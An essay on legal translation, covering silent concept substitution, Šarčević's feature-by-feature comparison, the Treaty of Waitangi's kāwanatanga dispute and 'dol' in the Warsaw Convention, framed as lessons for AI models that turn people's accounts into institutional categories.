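# When a User's Concept Has No Counterpart: Lessons from Legal Translation for AI Models

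## Why legal concepts do not match, and how translators respond

Legal translation means translating statutes, treaties, contracts, court papers and personal documents, usually for readers who live under another legal system. Differences between legal systems tend to cause more trouble than differences between languages. A legal system's rules determine which facts create a "mortgage" or "marriage" and which rights and duties follow. Another system may have a concept that only partly overlaps, or none at all. Harvey (2002), in *What's so Special about Legal Translation?*, attributes this to national legal systems having developed separately, without a shared body of knowledge comparable to the laws of mathematics.

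Doczekalska (2013), in *Comparative Law and Legal Translation in the Search for Functional Equivalents*, contrasts the legal translator with someone translating a mobile phone manual. The phone makes the call whatever word is on the call button, but what counts as a marriage depends on the country's law. When she wrote, two men could marry in Portugal but not in Poland. South Sudan recognised marriages to girls of thirteen, which every European country would treat as void. A man who takes a second wife while still married to the first has a valid marriage in Saudi Arabia but commits the crime of bigamy in many other countries.

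The *source concept* is the concept a translator has to convey, as it works in the system or mind it comes from. The *target concept* is the one the reader, court or official applies on reading the translation. The translator chooses the words, but the target concept depends heavily on what the reader already knows.

Similar mismatches occur within a single language. Harvey describes lawyers who "translate" the law into everyday words for their clients, and his definition of legal translation includes witness statements as well as statutes. An AI model does comparable work when it turns a person's story into a benefits claim or a statement for a court. This work involves three sets of concepts. A *user's concept* is what the person means by a word, including which cases they would and would not apply it to. An *institutional category* is a class that an official body has defined, with set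 conditions for entry and set consequences. The model also has concepts from its training, which may match neither.

Even everyday words can lack an exact counterpart. *Comparative law outside the ivory tower*, an article on comparative law and translation in legal practice, compares the concept of a "road traffic accident" in English and Polish. The Polish police record an incident with injury or death as a *wypadek* and one that only damages property as a *kolizja*, and ordinary speakers seem to make the same distinction. The English concept covers both. A Polish claimant in an English injury case who once dented a bumper in a minor collision may therefore honestly deny any earlier accident. If the collision comes to light later, the claimant may have to pay for new medical evidence, and the court may doubt their truthfulness. The collision is a *boundary case*, a situation that one of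 two similar concepts covers and the other does not. An AI model that wrote "no previous accidents" on the claimant's behalf would make the same mistake.

### Silent concept substitution

In the accident example, everyone used the dictionary equivalent, but the English solicitor still ended up with a different concept from the claimant's. *Silent concept substitution* means replacing a source concept with a different one without telling the people who rely on the result.

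A substituted concept is usually harder to notice than a wrong or vague word. If a translator renders the English offence of battery with the Polish word for a power cell, any reader will see the mistake, whereas a substituted concept usually makes sense in context. A vague phrase such as "a security over property" leaves readers unsure what kind of security the writer means, so they can ask. A substituted concept gives them a definite idea and therefore no reason to ask.

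Substitution is hardest to distinguish from an approximation that the translator has openly marked, because both may use the same word. An American translator of the French Civil Code used "mortgage" for *hypothèque* but told readers to understand it as limited to real property. Without that note, the same choice would have been a substitution.

Some translation gives readers no sign that it is translation. In *Legal terms that travel*, Peruzzo compares an English-language summary of an Italian Constitutional Court judgment with the Italian original. One sentence in the summary is a simplified reworking of the Italian text. The passages of Italian legislation that follow it are in quotation marks, although they have been translated. She finds the same practice in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which describe the domestic law of many countries in English or French. An official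 reading an AI-written summary is in much the same position as the readers of these texts, seeing a finished account with nothing to compare it with.

A common check is *back-translation*, in which someone translates the translation back into the original language and compares the result with the original. It would have missed the accident problem, because "accident" translates back to *wypadek*. A test for substitution has to cover boundary cases as well as words.

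### Comparing concepts feature by feature

In 1988, Susan Šarčević, a scholar of legal translation at the University of Rijeka in Croatia, set out a method for measuring such mismatches. She was writing for the makers of bilingual law dictionaries, who tended to list for each foreign term the nearest concept in the target legal system that serves the same purpose. Translators call this a *functional equivalent*. In *Terminological Incongruency in Legal Dictionaries for Translation*, Šarčević objects that this practice inevitably produces inaccuracy, because two concepts with the same purpose rarely share all their features.

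Her analysis starts from the distinction logicians and linguists draw between a term's *intension*, the essential properties that decide whether it applies, and its *extension*, the class of things to which it correctly applies. When she wrote, the English "bankruptcy", in its general sense, and the German *Konkurs* had the same intension, since both meant proceedings to distribute an insolvent person's property among the creditors. But their extensions differed, as she lists six kinds of English insolvency proceedings and only two German ones. Terms can also share an extension but differ in intension, most often in criminal law, where two systems may punish the same act under differently defined offences. Terms that differ in both are more common than either case.

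Šarčević describes two patterns of partial overlap. In *intersection*, each concept has some features that the other lacks. In *inclusion*, one concept has all the features of the other and at least one more. When the shared part is large or the extra part is small, she calls this *near equivalence*, and she thinks translators can safely rely on a dictionary only where it guarantees at least this degree of overlap. Concepts from two legal systems can fall short of near equivalence even when the systems share a language. *Functional Equivalence and Legal Dynamism* (Id-youss and Steurs, 2013) gives the example of the Dutch word *misdrijf*, which covers all criminal acts in Belgium but only relatively serious ones in the Netherlands. A Belgian reader could therefore misunderstand the word in a judgment from the Netherlands.

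Šarčević says that a linguist asks for the English equivalent of *hypothèque*, while a lawyer asks how people secure a debt at common law and what happens to the parties if they do it that way. She therefore compares concepts by their function, their *scope of application* (the range of cases a concept covers) and their *legal effect* (what follows in law once the concept applies). Her main example compares *hypothèque* with the common-law mortgage.

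| Concept | Function: security for payment of a debt | Scope: immovables (land and buildings) | Scope: movables | Legal effect: ownership passes to the creditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hypothèque* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mortgage (strict sense) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This is an example of inclusion, since the mortgage has every feature of the *hypothèque* and two more. The two serve the same function, so a dictionary that considered only function would list the words as equivalents. Most of the dictionaries she consulted did so without comment.

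The difference in scope matters more when translating from English into French than from French into English. As far as scope goes, a translator can write "mortgage" for *hypothèque* in any context, so long as the reader understands that it covers only land and buildings. But a translator can write *hypothèque* for "mortgage" only where the text concerns land and buildings, because nobody can grant a *hypothèque* over a ship's cargo or a piano. In her view, a short dictionary note about scope would be enough to prevent this mistake.

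Context cannot resolve the mismatch in the last column. A mortgage in the strict sense transfers legal title and the right to possession to the creditor, and the property returns to the debtor once the debt is paid. A *hypothèque* creates only a charge on property that the debtor still owns. A French reader who sees *hypothèque* without explanation in a translated English deed will therefore assume that the borrower is still the owner, and may draw the wrong conclusions about who can sell the house or live in it.

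Šarčević's remedy is *lexical expansion*, which means adding words to the target term to broaden or narrow its meaning to fit the source concept. Her example is *hypothèque translative*, roughly "title-transferring hypothèque", which J.A.C. Smith proposed in a dictionary. A French reader can understand the institution's purpose from the noun and see from the adjective that one familiar consequence of a hypothèque does not hold. The phrase does not resolve the difference over movables, so the translator still has to watch the context.

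All this describes the mortgage in its strict, older sense. A lender on an English house today normally takes a charge and leaves title with the borrower, which is much closer to the *hypothèque*. The adjective that corrected the translation of the older mortgage would make a translation of this one inaccurate. Id-youss and Steurs treat this as a general weakness of functional equivalents. Their example is Belgium, which opened marriage to same-sex couples on 1 June 2003 and so changed the concept without changing the word. A legislature in either legal system can turn a good equivalent into a bad one, and a glossary printed before the change will not show it.

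Šarčević adds a check on structure, meaning the branch of law each concept belongs to, because each branch has its own rules and remedies. Courts face the same question when they decide which of their own categories a foreign institution or claim falls under. This decision, called *characterisation*, can settle a case before anyone has looked at the details.

In her later work, as Doczekalska summarises it, Šarčević turned the comparison into a rule of acceptance. A near equivalent is always acceptable, a non-equivalent never is, and a partial equivalent is acceptable only if it corresponds to the source term in structure, scope and legal effect. Id-youss and Steurs broadly accept the method, but point out that it depends on imprecise words like "most", "some" and "few". They also ask whether the list of essential features should come from statutory definitions or the judgment of practising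 lawyers. No list of essential features for marriage is as settled as the fact that a square has four equal sides. The table is still useful because translators using it have to say which feature has been lost, but two competent people could fill in the rows differently.

### Five strategies

Translators have five main ways to render a concept that the target system lacks, and often they combine them.

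**Functional equivalent.** Martin Weston, who wrote a guide to the French legal system for English readers, notes that translators will often render *avocat de la défense* as "counsel for the defence". Readers understand this at once, but the typical problem is that they also assume parts of the target concept that don't fit. An English reader, for example, may picture a barrister. The translation blog Transblawg's *Functional and formal equivalence in legal translation* (2019) discusses the same example and notes that many readers of English translations live outside England, some of them outside the common law, so it is not obvious which legal system's "counsel" the word should call to mind.

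**Literal translation** renders the words or parts of the source term, whether or not a matching concept exists. Lawyers long treated it as the only safe method for legal texts. It can produce an empty phrase, such as something like "nameless company" for *naamloze vennootschap*, a Dutch and Belgian form of company. Worse, it can produce a phrase that already means something else. The Polish word *kolizja*, which implies that nobody was hurt, becomes "collision" in English. But according to *Comparative law outside the ivory tower*, the preferred term in criminal proceedings under current guidance in England and Wales is "road traffic collision", particularly where someone has died or suffered serious injury.

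**Borrowing** keeps the source term, untranslated or respelled. Several countries whose law has no trusts have kept the English word "trust", and British law adopted *acquis communautaire*, the European Union's name for its accumulated body of law. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works on unifying private law, decided to borrow "force majeure" and "hardship" in all language versions of its instruments. Šarčević's *Legal Translation and Translation Theory* (2000) recommends borrowing for treaties, arguing that a national court that meets a foreign term must apply the foreign concept. That seems optimistic, because courts can also interpret a foreign word through the nearest domestic concept. A lay reader learns nothing from a borrowed term without an explanation.

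**Descriptive paraphrase** states the features of the source concept instead of naming a target concept. *An approach to translating the law* explains that a *naamloze vennootschap* is a "public limited liability company" but not a "public limited company", because the second name belongs to companies incorporated in Britain. An editor who cuts "liability" for style turns a neutral description into a false claim that the company is British. Paraphrases also get long, and deciding which features matter is already an interpretation of foreign law.

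A **neologism** is a new term for a concept that the target language lacks. The drafters of European Union law use neologisms, as well as neutral terms that belong to no national system, so that readers in the member states do not mistake a Union concept for one of their own. Doczekalska says the awkwardness of these texts is therefore often deliberate. A neologism has no settled meaning at first, so readers will guess at one from its parts. Readers of the Māori text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi could have done this with *kāwanatanga*, which stands for "sovereignty" but is built on a Māori form of "governor".

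Canada's federal Crown Liability Act made the state liable for a "tort", a civil wrong at common law. The Act also had to apply in Quebec, whose private law follows the French tradition and has no torts. The French text combined *délit civil*, an expanded form of a term Quebec lawyers knew, with a definition that tied it to Quebec's own law for matters arising there. In *Mart Steel Corp. v. R.*, lawyers for the Crown later argued that the word "tort" proved Parliament had never meant the Act to apply in Quebec. The Federal Court rejected the argument, citing the French text.

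### The dispute over functional equivalents

Functional equivalents have attracted the strongest support of the five techniques, and the most suspicion. Weston called them the "ideal method of translation". Id-youss and Steurs cite Gérard-René de Groot, a comparative lawyer, for a similar view. They also cite Jean-Claude Gémar, a Canadian specialist in legal language, who recommends the technique because the reader can understand the result while the translator stays faithful to the source. This argument is persuasive because people use legal translations to marry, trade, make claims and defend themselves, and a page of foreign terms with footnotes may not help them do so.

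Supporters can also appeal to comparative law. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz, whose textbook made the functional method standard, held that institutions of different legal systems are comparable only if they solve the same factual problem. Names and doctrines can mislead, so lawyers should look at the problem each institution solves. If experts find the foreign counterpart of a legal institution this way, it would seem natural for translators to use the same counterpart.

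Doczekalska shows why this does not quite follow. A comparative lawyer starts from a social problem and asks how each system deals with it. Two institutions that address the same problem count as functional equivalents even if their legal effects differ, and the lawyer may want to study those differences. A translator starts from a term and needs another term that will lead the reader to corresponding effects. "Function" therefore refers mainly to a rule's aim in comparative law and mainly to its results in translation. The comparative lawyer's finding gives the translator a candidate, whose structure, scope and effect still have to be checked. For example, a comparative lawyer would readily treat the *hypothèque* and the strict mortgage as functional equivalents, but their legal effects do not correspond closely enough for a translator to do the same.

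Šarčević's own support for functional equivalents is conditional in the same way. She would correct the mismatch by lexical expansion where possible and otherwise reject the equivalent.

The main objection to the technique is that it imports the target system's consequences. The best evidence for this is a Quebec railway case that Šarčević recounts, *Gulf Oil Canada v. Canadien Pacifique* (1979). A truck had hit a locomotive, and Gulf Oil sued the railway for breach of contract. Under a federal order, the English text freed a carrier from liability for loss caused by an "act of God". The French text used *cas fortuit ou de force majeure*, the nearest concept in Quebec's civil law. The two concepts overlap, but a collision with a third party's truck could count as a *cas fortuit* in Quebec and would not count as an act of God in a common-law province. The Superior Court of Quebec followed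 the French text and excused the railway. The court explained that a translator who wanted judges to use the common-law concept could have signalled this with the literal *acte de Dieu*. That translation would have worked better because it sounds odd in French, which would have prompted the judge to consult the common law.

An earlier case, *Laliberté v. Larue* (1931), had the opposite outcome. The English version of Quebec's civil code used "mortgage" for *nantissement*, a civil-law pledge, and a group of bondholders argued that the English word gave them title to the real estate. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the argument because the legislature had not intended to introduce a new institution into Quebec's law of property. The functional equivalent did no damage because the court interpreted it as the civil-law concept it translated. A section of the Official Languages Act of 1969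 in effect made this approach a rule for such statutes. Šarčević regrets that the approach has outlasted the section, which was repealed, because it allows translators to use loose equivalents and leave the courts to correct them.

The two cases suggest that a functional equivalent imports foreign consequences only when the person applying the text takes the term at face value. The judges in *Laliberté* had reason not to, because they knew that the code was Quebec law and had both versions in front of them. Most people who rely on a translation have only one version and do not know what the other contains.

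The usual reply in the dispute is that nobody can rank the strategies in general. Šarčević argues that the choice depends first on which law will govern the text. She disagrees with Hans Vermeer, a German translation theorist who held that the purpose of a translation determines how to make it. Vermeer's example was an insurance contract, where the translator should use the target language's formulas if people will work with the translation, and imitate the source's formulas if it will serve as evidence in court. But a judge uses a term to work out where to look for its definition, so a contract under German law needs terms that lead back to German law, whatever anyone plans to do with the translation.

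Prieto Ramos (2022), in *Legal translation*, argues that the choice of technique also depends on the readers, and that no technique can be judged good or bad in general. He compares three jobs. The translation of a Scottish divorce decree for the Spanish administration has to help officials recognise Scottish bodies and concepts as Scottish. A contract between an American retail chain and a Mexican textile supplier will bind both sides, so the translator works with the concepts of both legal systems and will probably have several acceptable options. An international banking agreement becomes a source of law in each official language, for readers in many countries, and its translator has to use the international organisation's terminology. A functional equivalent could suit the contract but mislead readers of the other two documents.

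This seems right, but it assumes that the translator knows who will read the text. Peruzzo points out that translations of national law for an international public often have no identifiable reader, so the translator has no particular target system to compare with. English makes this harder because its legal vocabulary carries common-law concepts, even when a Slovene lawyer writes for an Italian one.

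When a person's account is sent to an office, the official needs the facts to decide whether a legal category applies. A translator or model that replaces the facts with the category has already made that decision, and the official may not realise that there was one to make. Using the office's category as a functional equivalent can seem easy in these cases, because the reader is known and the governing law is the office's own. The Scottish divorce decree is nevertheless a better guide here than the contract. For example, an English solicitor who reads "Another car once dented the claimant's bumper in Poland and nobody was hurt" can decide whether the incident counts as an accident, which would be impossible if the translation said only "no previous accidents".

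## The Treaty of Waitangi: two texts and two understandings of sovereignty

The Treaty of Waitangi is an agreement that the British Crown made with Māori chiefs (*rangatira*) in 1840, and New Zealanders still disagree about whether the chiefs gave up sovereignty by signing it. Much of the disagreement is about its translation into Māori. William Hobson, a Royal Navy captain sent by Britain to negotiate, had an English draft ready on 4 February. Henry Williams, a missionary who had lived among northern Māori for sixteen years, translated it overnight with his son Edward. The next day, chiefs gathered at Waitangi in the far north to hear the Māori text read aloud and to question Hobson about it.

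According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014), 43 to 46 chiefs signed at Waitangi on 6 February, six at Waimate on 10 February and 64 at Mangungu on 12 February. (The Tribunal is a permanent commission that inquires into Māori claims against the Crown.) Over the following months officials and missionaries took copies round the country, and about 540 chiefs signed in all, only 39 of them on a copy in English. Nearly all the signatories therefore agreed to the Māori translation, and most could not have compared it with the English.

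### What the chiefs gave and what they kept

In Article 1 the chiefs give something to the Queen, and in Article 2 she guarantees something to them. The last column of the table comes from the Waitangi Tribunal's *Translation of the te reo Māori text*. Sir Hugh Kawharu, a former Tribunal member, made the translation to show how Māori would have understood what they signed.

| Point | English text | Māori text | Kawharu's translation of the Māori |
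|---|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs give (Article 1) | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | *te kāwanatanga katoa* | "the complete government" |
| What they keep (Article 2) | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" | *te tino rangatiratanga* | "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" |
| What they keep it over (Article 2) | Lands, estates, forests, fisheries and other properties | *wenua*, *kāinga* and *taonga katoa* | Lands, villages and all their treasures |
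| Sale of land (Article 2) | The Queen has an exclusive right of pre-emption | *hokonga* (buying and selling) | The chiefs will sell land to the Queen at an agreed price |

*Kāwanatanga* was coined from *kāwana*, the English "governor" in Māori pronunciation, and *-tanga*, an ending that turns a word for a person into a word for that person's office or authority. *Rangatiratanga* comes from *rangatira*, "chief", in the same way. A Māori listener would therefore have heard the chiefs give away governorship and keep chieftainship. Everyone present knew chieftainship from living under it. New Zealand had never had a governor, so to understand governorship they relied on what Hobson and the missionaries said about it and on what they knew of governors elsewhere.

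In a note on *kāwanatanga*, Kawharu says the signatories could not have understood it to mean sovereignty, because they had no such idea from experience or culture. His other notes support this reading. *Tino* has the sense of "quintessential", so a chief would have taken Article 2 as a promise of complete control according to custom. *Taonga* covers sacred places and ancestral lore as well as property. The preamble calls even the Queen's negotiator a *rangatira*.

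Kawharu may overstate the chiefs' lack of experience. Hongi Hika, a chief of the northern Ngāpuhi people, had met George IV in England in 1820. *Reconciling the Treaty/te Tiriti Through the Discourse of Civil Government/Kāwanatanga* (Carpenter, 2025) mentions a deputation that Ngāpuhi and the southern Ngāi Tahu sent to the governor of New South Wales in 1831, after attackers had used a European ship to surprise Ngāi Tahu. Some chiefs clearly knew that kings and governors had power. But the governor they knew best ruled British colonists in Sydney, and they had gone to him for redress after a British captain's misconduct. That experience would have fit a fairly narrow idea of *kāwanatanga*.

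### Whether another word was available

Henry Williams had translated the idea of sovereignty differently in an earlier document, the Declaration of Independence that a group of northern chiefs signed in October 1835. James Busby, Britain's official representative in New Zealand, had drafted it in English. It declared that the chiefs alone held "all sovereign power and authority" in their territories. Williams translated this into Māori as *kīngitanga* (kingship) and *mana*, the authority of a chief, which Māori regarded as partly spiritual.

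*Kāwanatanga* also appears in the Declaration, where it stands for any "function of government", which the chiefs would allow only people they had appointed to exercise. The Declaration's word for "independence" is *rangatiratanga*. A chief who remembered these words in 1840 had good reason to think he was delegating a function of government to Hobson and keeping his own independence.

The historian Ruth Ross made the comparison famous in a 1972 article. She argued that Article 1 should have used *mana*, and that its absence was "no accidental oversight" on Henry Williams's part. She also thought that the missionaries' Māori, full of English and biblical ideas, was close to a foreign language for the chiefs. The Tribunal later described her article as probably the most important modern advance in interpreting the Treaty, a description that the law professor David Williams quotes in *He Whakaputanga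 me te Tiriti* (2014), his review of the Tribunal's report.

The evidence for Ross's two claims is unequal. The 1835 text shows that another rendering existed and that the translator knew it, but not that he meant to deceive anyone. When Bishop George Selwyn later asked Henry Williams what he had told the chiefs, Williams replied that he had "no doubt" they knew they were surrendering the government of the country for ever. Williams might have chosen *kāwanatanga* because he wanted signatures and the word sounded harmless, or because he thought the Crown was asking for government and the word was accurate. His motive hardly matters to the question of substitution, since a translator can replace a concept in good faith.

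It is also uncertain whether *mana* would have worked better. At a national conference of chiefs that the government called at Kohimarama in 1860, Arama Karaka of Te Uri o Hau recalled consenting "that the Queen's mana should be my mana". A chief could therefore use the word for the Queen's authority, but Arama Karaka seems to have meant a *mana* that he would share in, which is not the same as surrendering his own outright.

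### The Tribunal's finding

In 2014 the Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 did not cede sovereignty, by which it meant the authority to make and enforce law over their people and territories. They agreed to share power as equals with the Governor, who would control British subjects and so protect Māori. Where the two populations mixed, the parties would have to work out case by case who had authority.

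The Tribunal relied less on the dictionary meaning of *kāwanatanga* than on what people said at the meetings. It accepted that Britain had entered the negotiation intending to acquire power over everyone in the country, but Hobson and his agents did not say so clearly. They talked about protection and about controlling British subjects, and assured the chiefs that they would keep their independence and full chiefly authority. The chiefs asked in their speeches for further assurances, including that the Governor would be their equal. The Tribunal held that because Britain had drafted and explained the Treaty, it was responsible for making its intentions clear. The agreement consists of what the chiefs accepted based on those explanations and does not include Britain's unspoken intentions.

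By this reasoning, an oral explanation could have repaired the translation. Had Hobson told the chiefs that his courts would try Māori for offences against other Māori, *kāwanatanga* could have carried that meaning from then on. The Tribunal thinks the actual explanation widened the gap.

The record of those meetings is poor. David Williams notes that it consists largely of documents written in English by partisan observers. The Tribunal also relied on oral traditions that Ngāpuhi elders had preserved, and Crown lawyers objected that no reliable document supported some of them. The finding covers only the three February signings, and the Tribunal did not say how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises today. Ministers responded that the Crown has sovereignty and that the report did not change this.

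### The case that *kāwanatanga* was accurate

In *One Faith, One Love, One Law*, Wyatt (2026) argues that Ross compared the translation with the wrong source concept. Ross had asked whether *kāwanatanga* adequately conveyed "territorial sovereignty", which combines authority over people with rights in the land itself. The Crown did claim that kind of sovereignty by the twentieth century. In Wyatt's view, though, the Crown in 1840 wanted an overriding authority to govern and make laws, without title to Māori land. If so, *kāwanatanga* ("governorship") is a good translation.

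Her evidence begins with James Stephen, the Colonial Office lawyer who wrote most of Hobson's instructions. In July 1839 he predicted that Māori would confuse sovereignty with property, and that Hobson would have to reassure them about their land. William Swainson, the colony's first Attorney-General, wrote that Hobson did so, telling the chiefs that "the Sovereignty, and not the land" would pass to the Queen. Nōpera Panakareao, a chief of Te Rarawa, said that the Queen would get the shadow of the land and Māori would keep the substance, an image New Zealanders still quote. William Martin, the first Chief Justice, described a single set of governing powers that the British called "Sovereignty" and Māori called "Kawanatanga". According to Martin, the Crown first claimed a power to take land without its owners' consent in 1860, during a dispute in Taranaki. Wyatt concludes that only the Crown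 changed its position.

Wyatt reads Article 2 in the same way. Ross took *rangatiratanga* as a promise of independence and cited Martin's phrase "full Chiefship" in support. Wyatt points out that Martin's sentence continues "in respect of all their lands", and that Martin called the guarantee "a simple right of property" which had nothing to do with government.

She also rejects the view that the chiefs were confused. At Waitangi the chief Te Kemara said he was afraid of being judged, condemned and hanged, which would make little sense if he thought the Governor would rule only settlers. Another Ngāpuhi chief, Hara, helped a British officer collect signatures elsewhere by drawing a diagram with the Queen above the chiefs, as the chiefs were above their tribes. In 1842 George Clarke, the official responsible for protecting Māori interests, reported that signatories acknowledged "the Queen's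 supremacy" but expected her officials to interfere only in disputes with Europeans and in serious matters such as war and murder.

Carpenter supports part of this case with evidence from the history of English. In about 25,000 pages of British periodicals, books and parliamentary debates, mostly from the 1830s, he found "government" roughly sixty times as often as "sovereignty". Samuel Johnson's dictionary, the standard dictionary of the time, defined a governor first as someone with supreme direction and only third as a ruler with delegated authority. In the Māori version of Psalm 22, God is the *kāwana* among the nations, so the word did not have to mean a minor official.

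However, the same verse of the psalm calls God's kingdom *rangatiratanga*, the treaty's word for what the chiefs kept. If we can read *kāwana* in its most exalted biblical sense, we can read *rangatiratanga* that way too, and then the chiefs gave up one kind of supreme authority while keeping another.

Wyatt's argument is strongest on land, where she cites several independent witnesses, and Stephen wrote before anyone had signed. It is weaker on authority over people. By her own account the Crown meant its laws to apply to Māori from the start, so her case also depends on the chiefs having understood this. Te Kemara's speech proves that he saw the danger, but not what he accepted in the end, because the chiefs were still asking for assurances and, on the Tribunal's account, received them. Hara was speaking to other chiefs in other places, and Martin and Swainson did not reach New Zealand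 until 1841. It is also difficult to read *rangatiratanga* purely as a property right when Article 2 applies it to villages, where a chief's authority was mostly over people.

### Fixing the source concept first

Everyone in this dispute has the same two texts, but they disagree about what "sovereignty" was in 1840. The Tribunal took its definition from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who described a supreme and uncontrolled authority held by Parliament. David Williams explains that the Tribunal had little choice, because the Crown argued that the chiefs had ceded exactly this kind of sovereignty and the claimants denied it. He adds that Blackstone's definition cannot account for the divided sovereignty and the mixture of laws in many British colonies of the time.

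He also describes a 1,109-page thesis that Ned Fletcher finished in the week the Tribunal published its report. Fletcher studied what the English text meant to the men who framed it. To do so, he first had to reconstruct the draft that Henry Williams had translated, which some historians had given up as lost. Fletcher concludes that Britain intended to govern British settlers while Māori tribal government and custom continued, and that the two texts therefore appear to reconcile.

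Fletcher and Wyatt both think the translation was faithful, but they disagree about what it conveyed. Suppose a Māori man had killed another member of his own *hapū* (clan) in 1841. Presumably the chiefs would have judged him on Fletcher's reading, and the Queen's courts on Wyatt's. Carpenter, who looks for a middle course, would also give the Governor authority over major crimes and warfare between tribes, but not over most of a *hapū*'s internal affairs. The Tribunal says that few if any chiefs would have expected the Governor to intervene in such affairs. It therefore agrees with Fletcher about who kept authority over Māori but, unlike him, does not find the texts compatible.

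Whether *kāwanatanga* was a substitution depends on which concept of sovereignty it was meant to translate. It falls far short of Blackstone's but loses very little of Fletcher's. A critic who takes the source concept from a modern understanding of the English word, as Wyatt accuses Ross of doing, can find a substitution that never took place or overlook one that did. It is safer to define the concept by asking which cases its authors would have included at the time.

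That comparison is incomplete, because an accurate word can still leave the listener with a different concept, and Martin himself conceded that the authority the Crown wanted had been "unknown" to Māori. *Kāwanatanga* also has to be judged together with *tino rangatiratanga*, since the promise of the second would have reduced whatever power a listener might have read into the first. On the evidence here, the translation seems more likely to have partly substituted one concept for another than to have been either faithful or fraudulent. The chiefs probably accepted a real authority over settlers and over trouble between the peoples, and many did not expect it to reach inside their own communities.

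### "Principles" in place of two texts

Parliament has never chosen between the two versions. The Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975, which created the Tribunal, includes both in its schedule, partly because of Ross's article. The Tribunal must have regard to both and has exclusive authority under the Act to decide issues raised by the differences between them. The test for a claim is whether the Crown acted inconsistently with the "principles" of the Treaty. According to the McGuinness Institute's *Principles of the Treaty of Waitangi Bill* (2026), the 1975 Act introduced these principles into legislation without defining them.

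The courts began to define the principles of the Treaty in 1987. The government was about to transfer large areas of Crown land to new state companies under the State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986, and the companies could then sell it beyond the reach of Māori claims. But the Act also prohibited the Crown from acting inconsistently with the principles of the Treaty. The New Zealand Māori Council sued, and the Court of Appeal held that the transfers would be unlawful without a system to protect the claims. The judges compared the relationship between the Crown and Māori to a partnership in which each side must act reasonably and with the utmost good faith. They did not need to decide whether the chiefs had ceded sovereignty or only *kāwanatanga*.

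The principles are in effect a third concept that New Zealand law uses in place of both originals. This is also a substitution, but it is made openly, and readers can still compare both texts in the schedule. It leaves people uncertain about what the principles require, because they learn this one case at a time.

David Seymour, leader of the ACT party, tried to end the uncertainty with a Treaty Principles Bill, which would have taken effect only if voters approved it in a referendum. Its first principle gave the government full power to govern and Parliament full power to make laws, which would have settled the old question of sovereignty in favour of the English text. Parliament defeated the bill by 112 votes to 11 on 10 April 2025.

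The government has meanwhile pursued a separate review of Treaty clauses. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty* sets out Cabinet's February 2026 decisions on 19 Acts. Several clauses would be removed. The rest would require officials to do no more than "take into account" the principles, even where the law now requires them to "give effect" to them. The review does not cover the clause behind the 1987 case.

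In the National Party's *Ensuring Treaty references are consistent* (2026), the Justice Minister, Paul Goldsmith, defended the change as a way to make the law predictable after decades of varying formulas. Two weeks earlier, Luke Fitzmaurice-Brown, a law lecturer quoted by Paewai (2026) in *'Damaging effect': Proposed changes to Treaty clauses revealed*, had warned that the Treaty would become one consideration among many. He thought the effect could be as damaging as the defeated bill's and harder for the public to see. In legal translation terms, the concept would keep its name but lose much of its legal effect. The change would also leave the Treaty principles undefined. In Scoop's *Treaty Reference Review Complete… “Treaty Principles” Still Exist*, Seymour called it an improvement but complained that nobody had yet said what the principles are.

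At the end of July 2026, the Tribunal called on the government to pause immediately and to design any amendments jointly with Māori. The government refused, according to *government rejects tribunal call to halt treaty clause review* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026). In September, *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (Tukaki, 2026) reported three new bills aimed at Treaty references, as the government hurried legislation through before the election.

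That election left neither bloc with a majority. Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon said on 27 November he was opening formal talks with the small Opportunity Party, whose support his coalition needs to stay in power. The next government's policy on Treaty clauses is therefore undecided, as is the future of the Tribunal. Luxon's two existing partners have announced plans to abolish it, as the Otago Daily Times' *ACT reveals plan to end Waitangi Tribunal* and *New Zealand First announces plan to abolish Waitangi Tribunal* reported.

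## "Dol" in the Warsaw Convention: one air crash judged under two concepts

The Warsaw Convention of 1929, which set uniform rules for international flights, has only one authentic text, in French. A judge in London or New York who read it in English was reading a translation. The phrase "wilful misconduct" in that translation could decide whether a dead passenger's family received $8,300 or compensation for their whole loss.

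The Convention was a bargain between airlines and passengers. As Mankiewicz (1971) explains in *The Warsaw Convention*, an injured passenger in 1929 normally had to prove that the airline was at fault. The Convention presumed fault unless the airline proved that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the damage. In return, it capped the damages. Article 25 removed the cap for serious wrongdoing by the airline or its staff. Hickey (1976) writes in *Breaking the Limit* that the drafters included this exception because some countries' public policy would not let a treaty protect people guilty of criminal or unlawful acts.

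The French text of Article 25 lifts the cap if the damage results from *dol*, or from a fault that the law of the court hearing the case treats as equivalent to *dol*. The English version, which Parliament attached to a 1932 British statute, translates *dol* as "wilful misconduct" both times.

### What each term covers

Under the usual definition of *dol*, given in Mah's thesis *The Warsaw Convention* (1996), the wrongdoer must intend the act, know that it is wrong and mean to cause damage. Some French authorities require less. In 1969 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, accepted a deliberate breach of contract as *dol* even without any wish to do harm.

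*Faute lourde* is gross negligence. French judges measured it against the conduct of a reasonable person in the same situation, so someone could commit it without realising anything was wrong. Several civil-law countries treat it as equivalent to *dol*, following an old Latin maxim.

Wilful misconduct depends on what the person knew. In *Horabin v. British Overseas Airways Corporation* (1952), the English judge compared two drivers who cross a traffic light just after it changes. One is negligent because he is going a little too fast and carelessly fails to stop. The other is in a hurry, sees the light change, knows he ought to stop and decides to risk it. He commits wilful misconduct, even though he has no wish to hit anyone.

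| Conduct | *Dol* in the usual sense | *Dol* or *faute lourde* | Wilful misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning to cause damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowingly taking a serious and wrongful risk, without wanting damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Being grossly careless without realising it | No | Yes | No |

Mankiewicz accordingly places wilful misconduct about halfway between *dol* and *faute lourde*. *KLM Royal Dutch Airlines Holland v. Tuller* (1961) belongs in the middle row. After a plane crashed into the River Shannon, a passenger named Tuller clung to the tail for hours before he drowned. The American court held that a jury could find wilful misconduct in the airline's failure to tell passengers where the life vests were and in the crew's failure to send a distress message. Nobody had intended Tuller to drown, so this was not *dol* in the usual sense.

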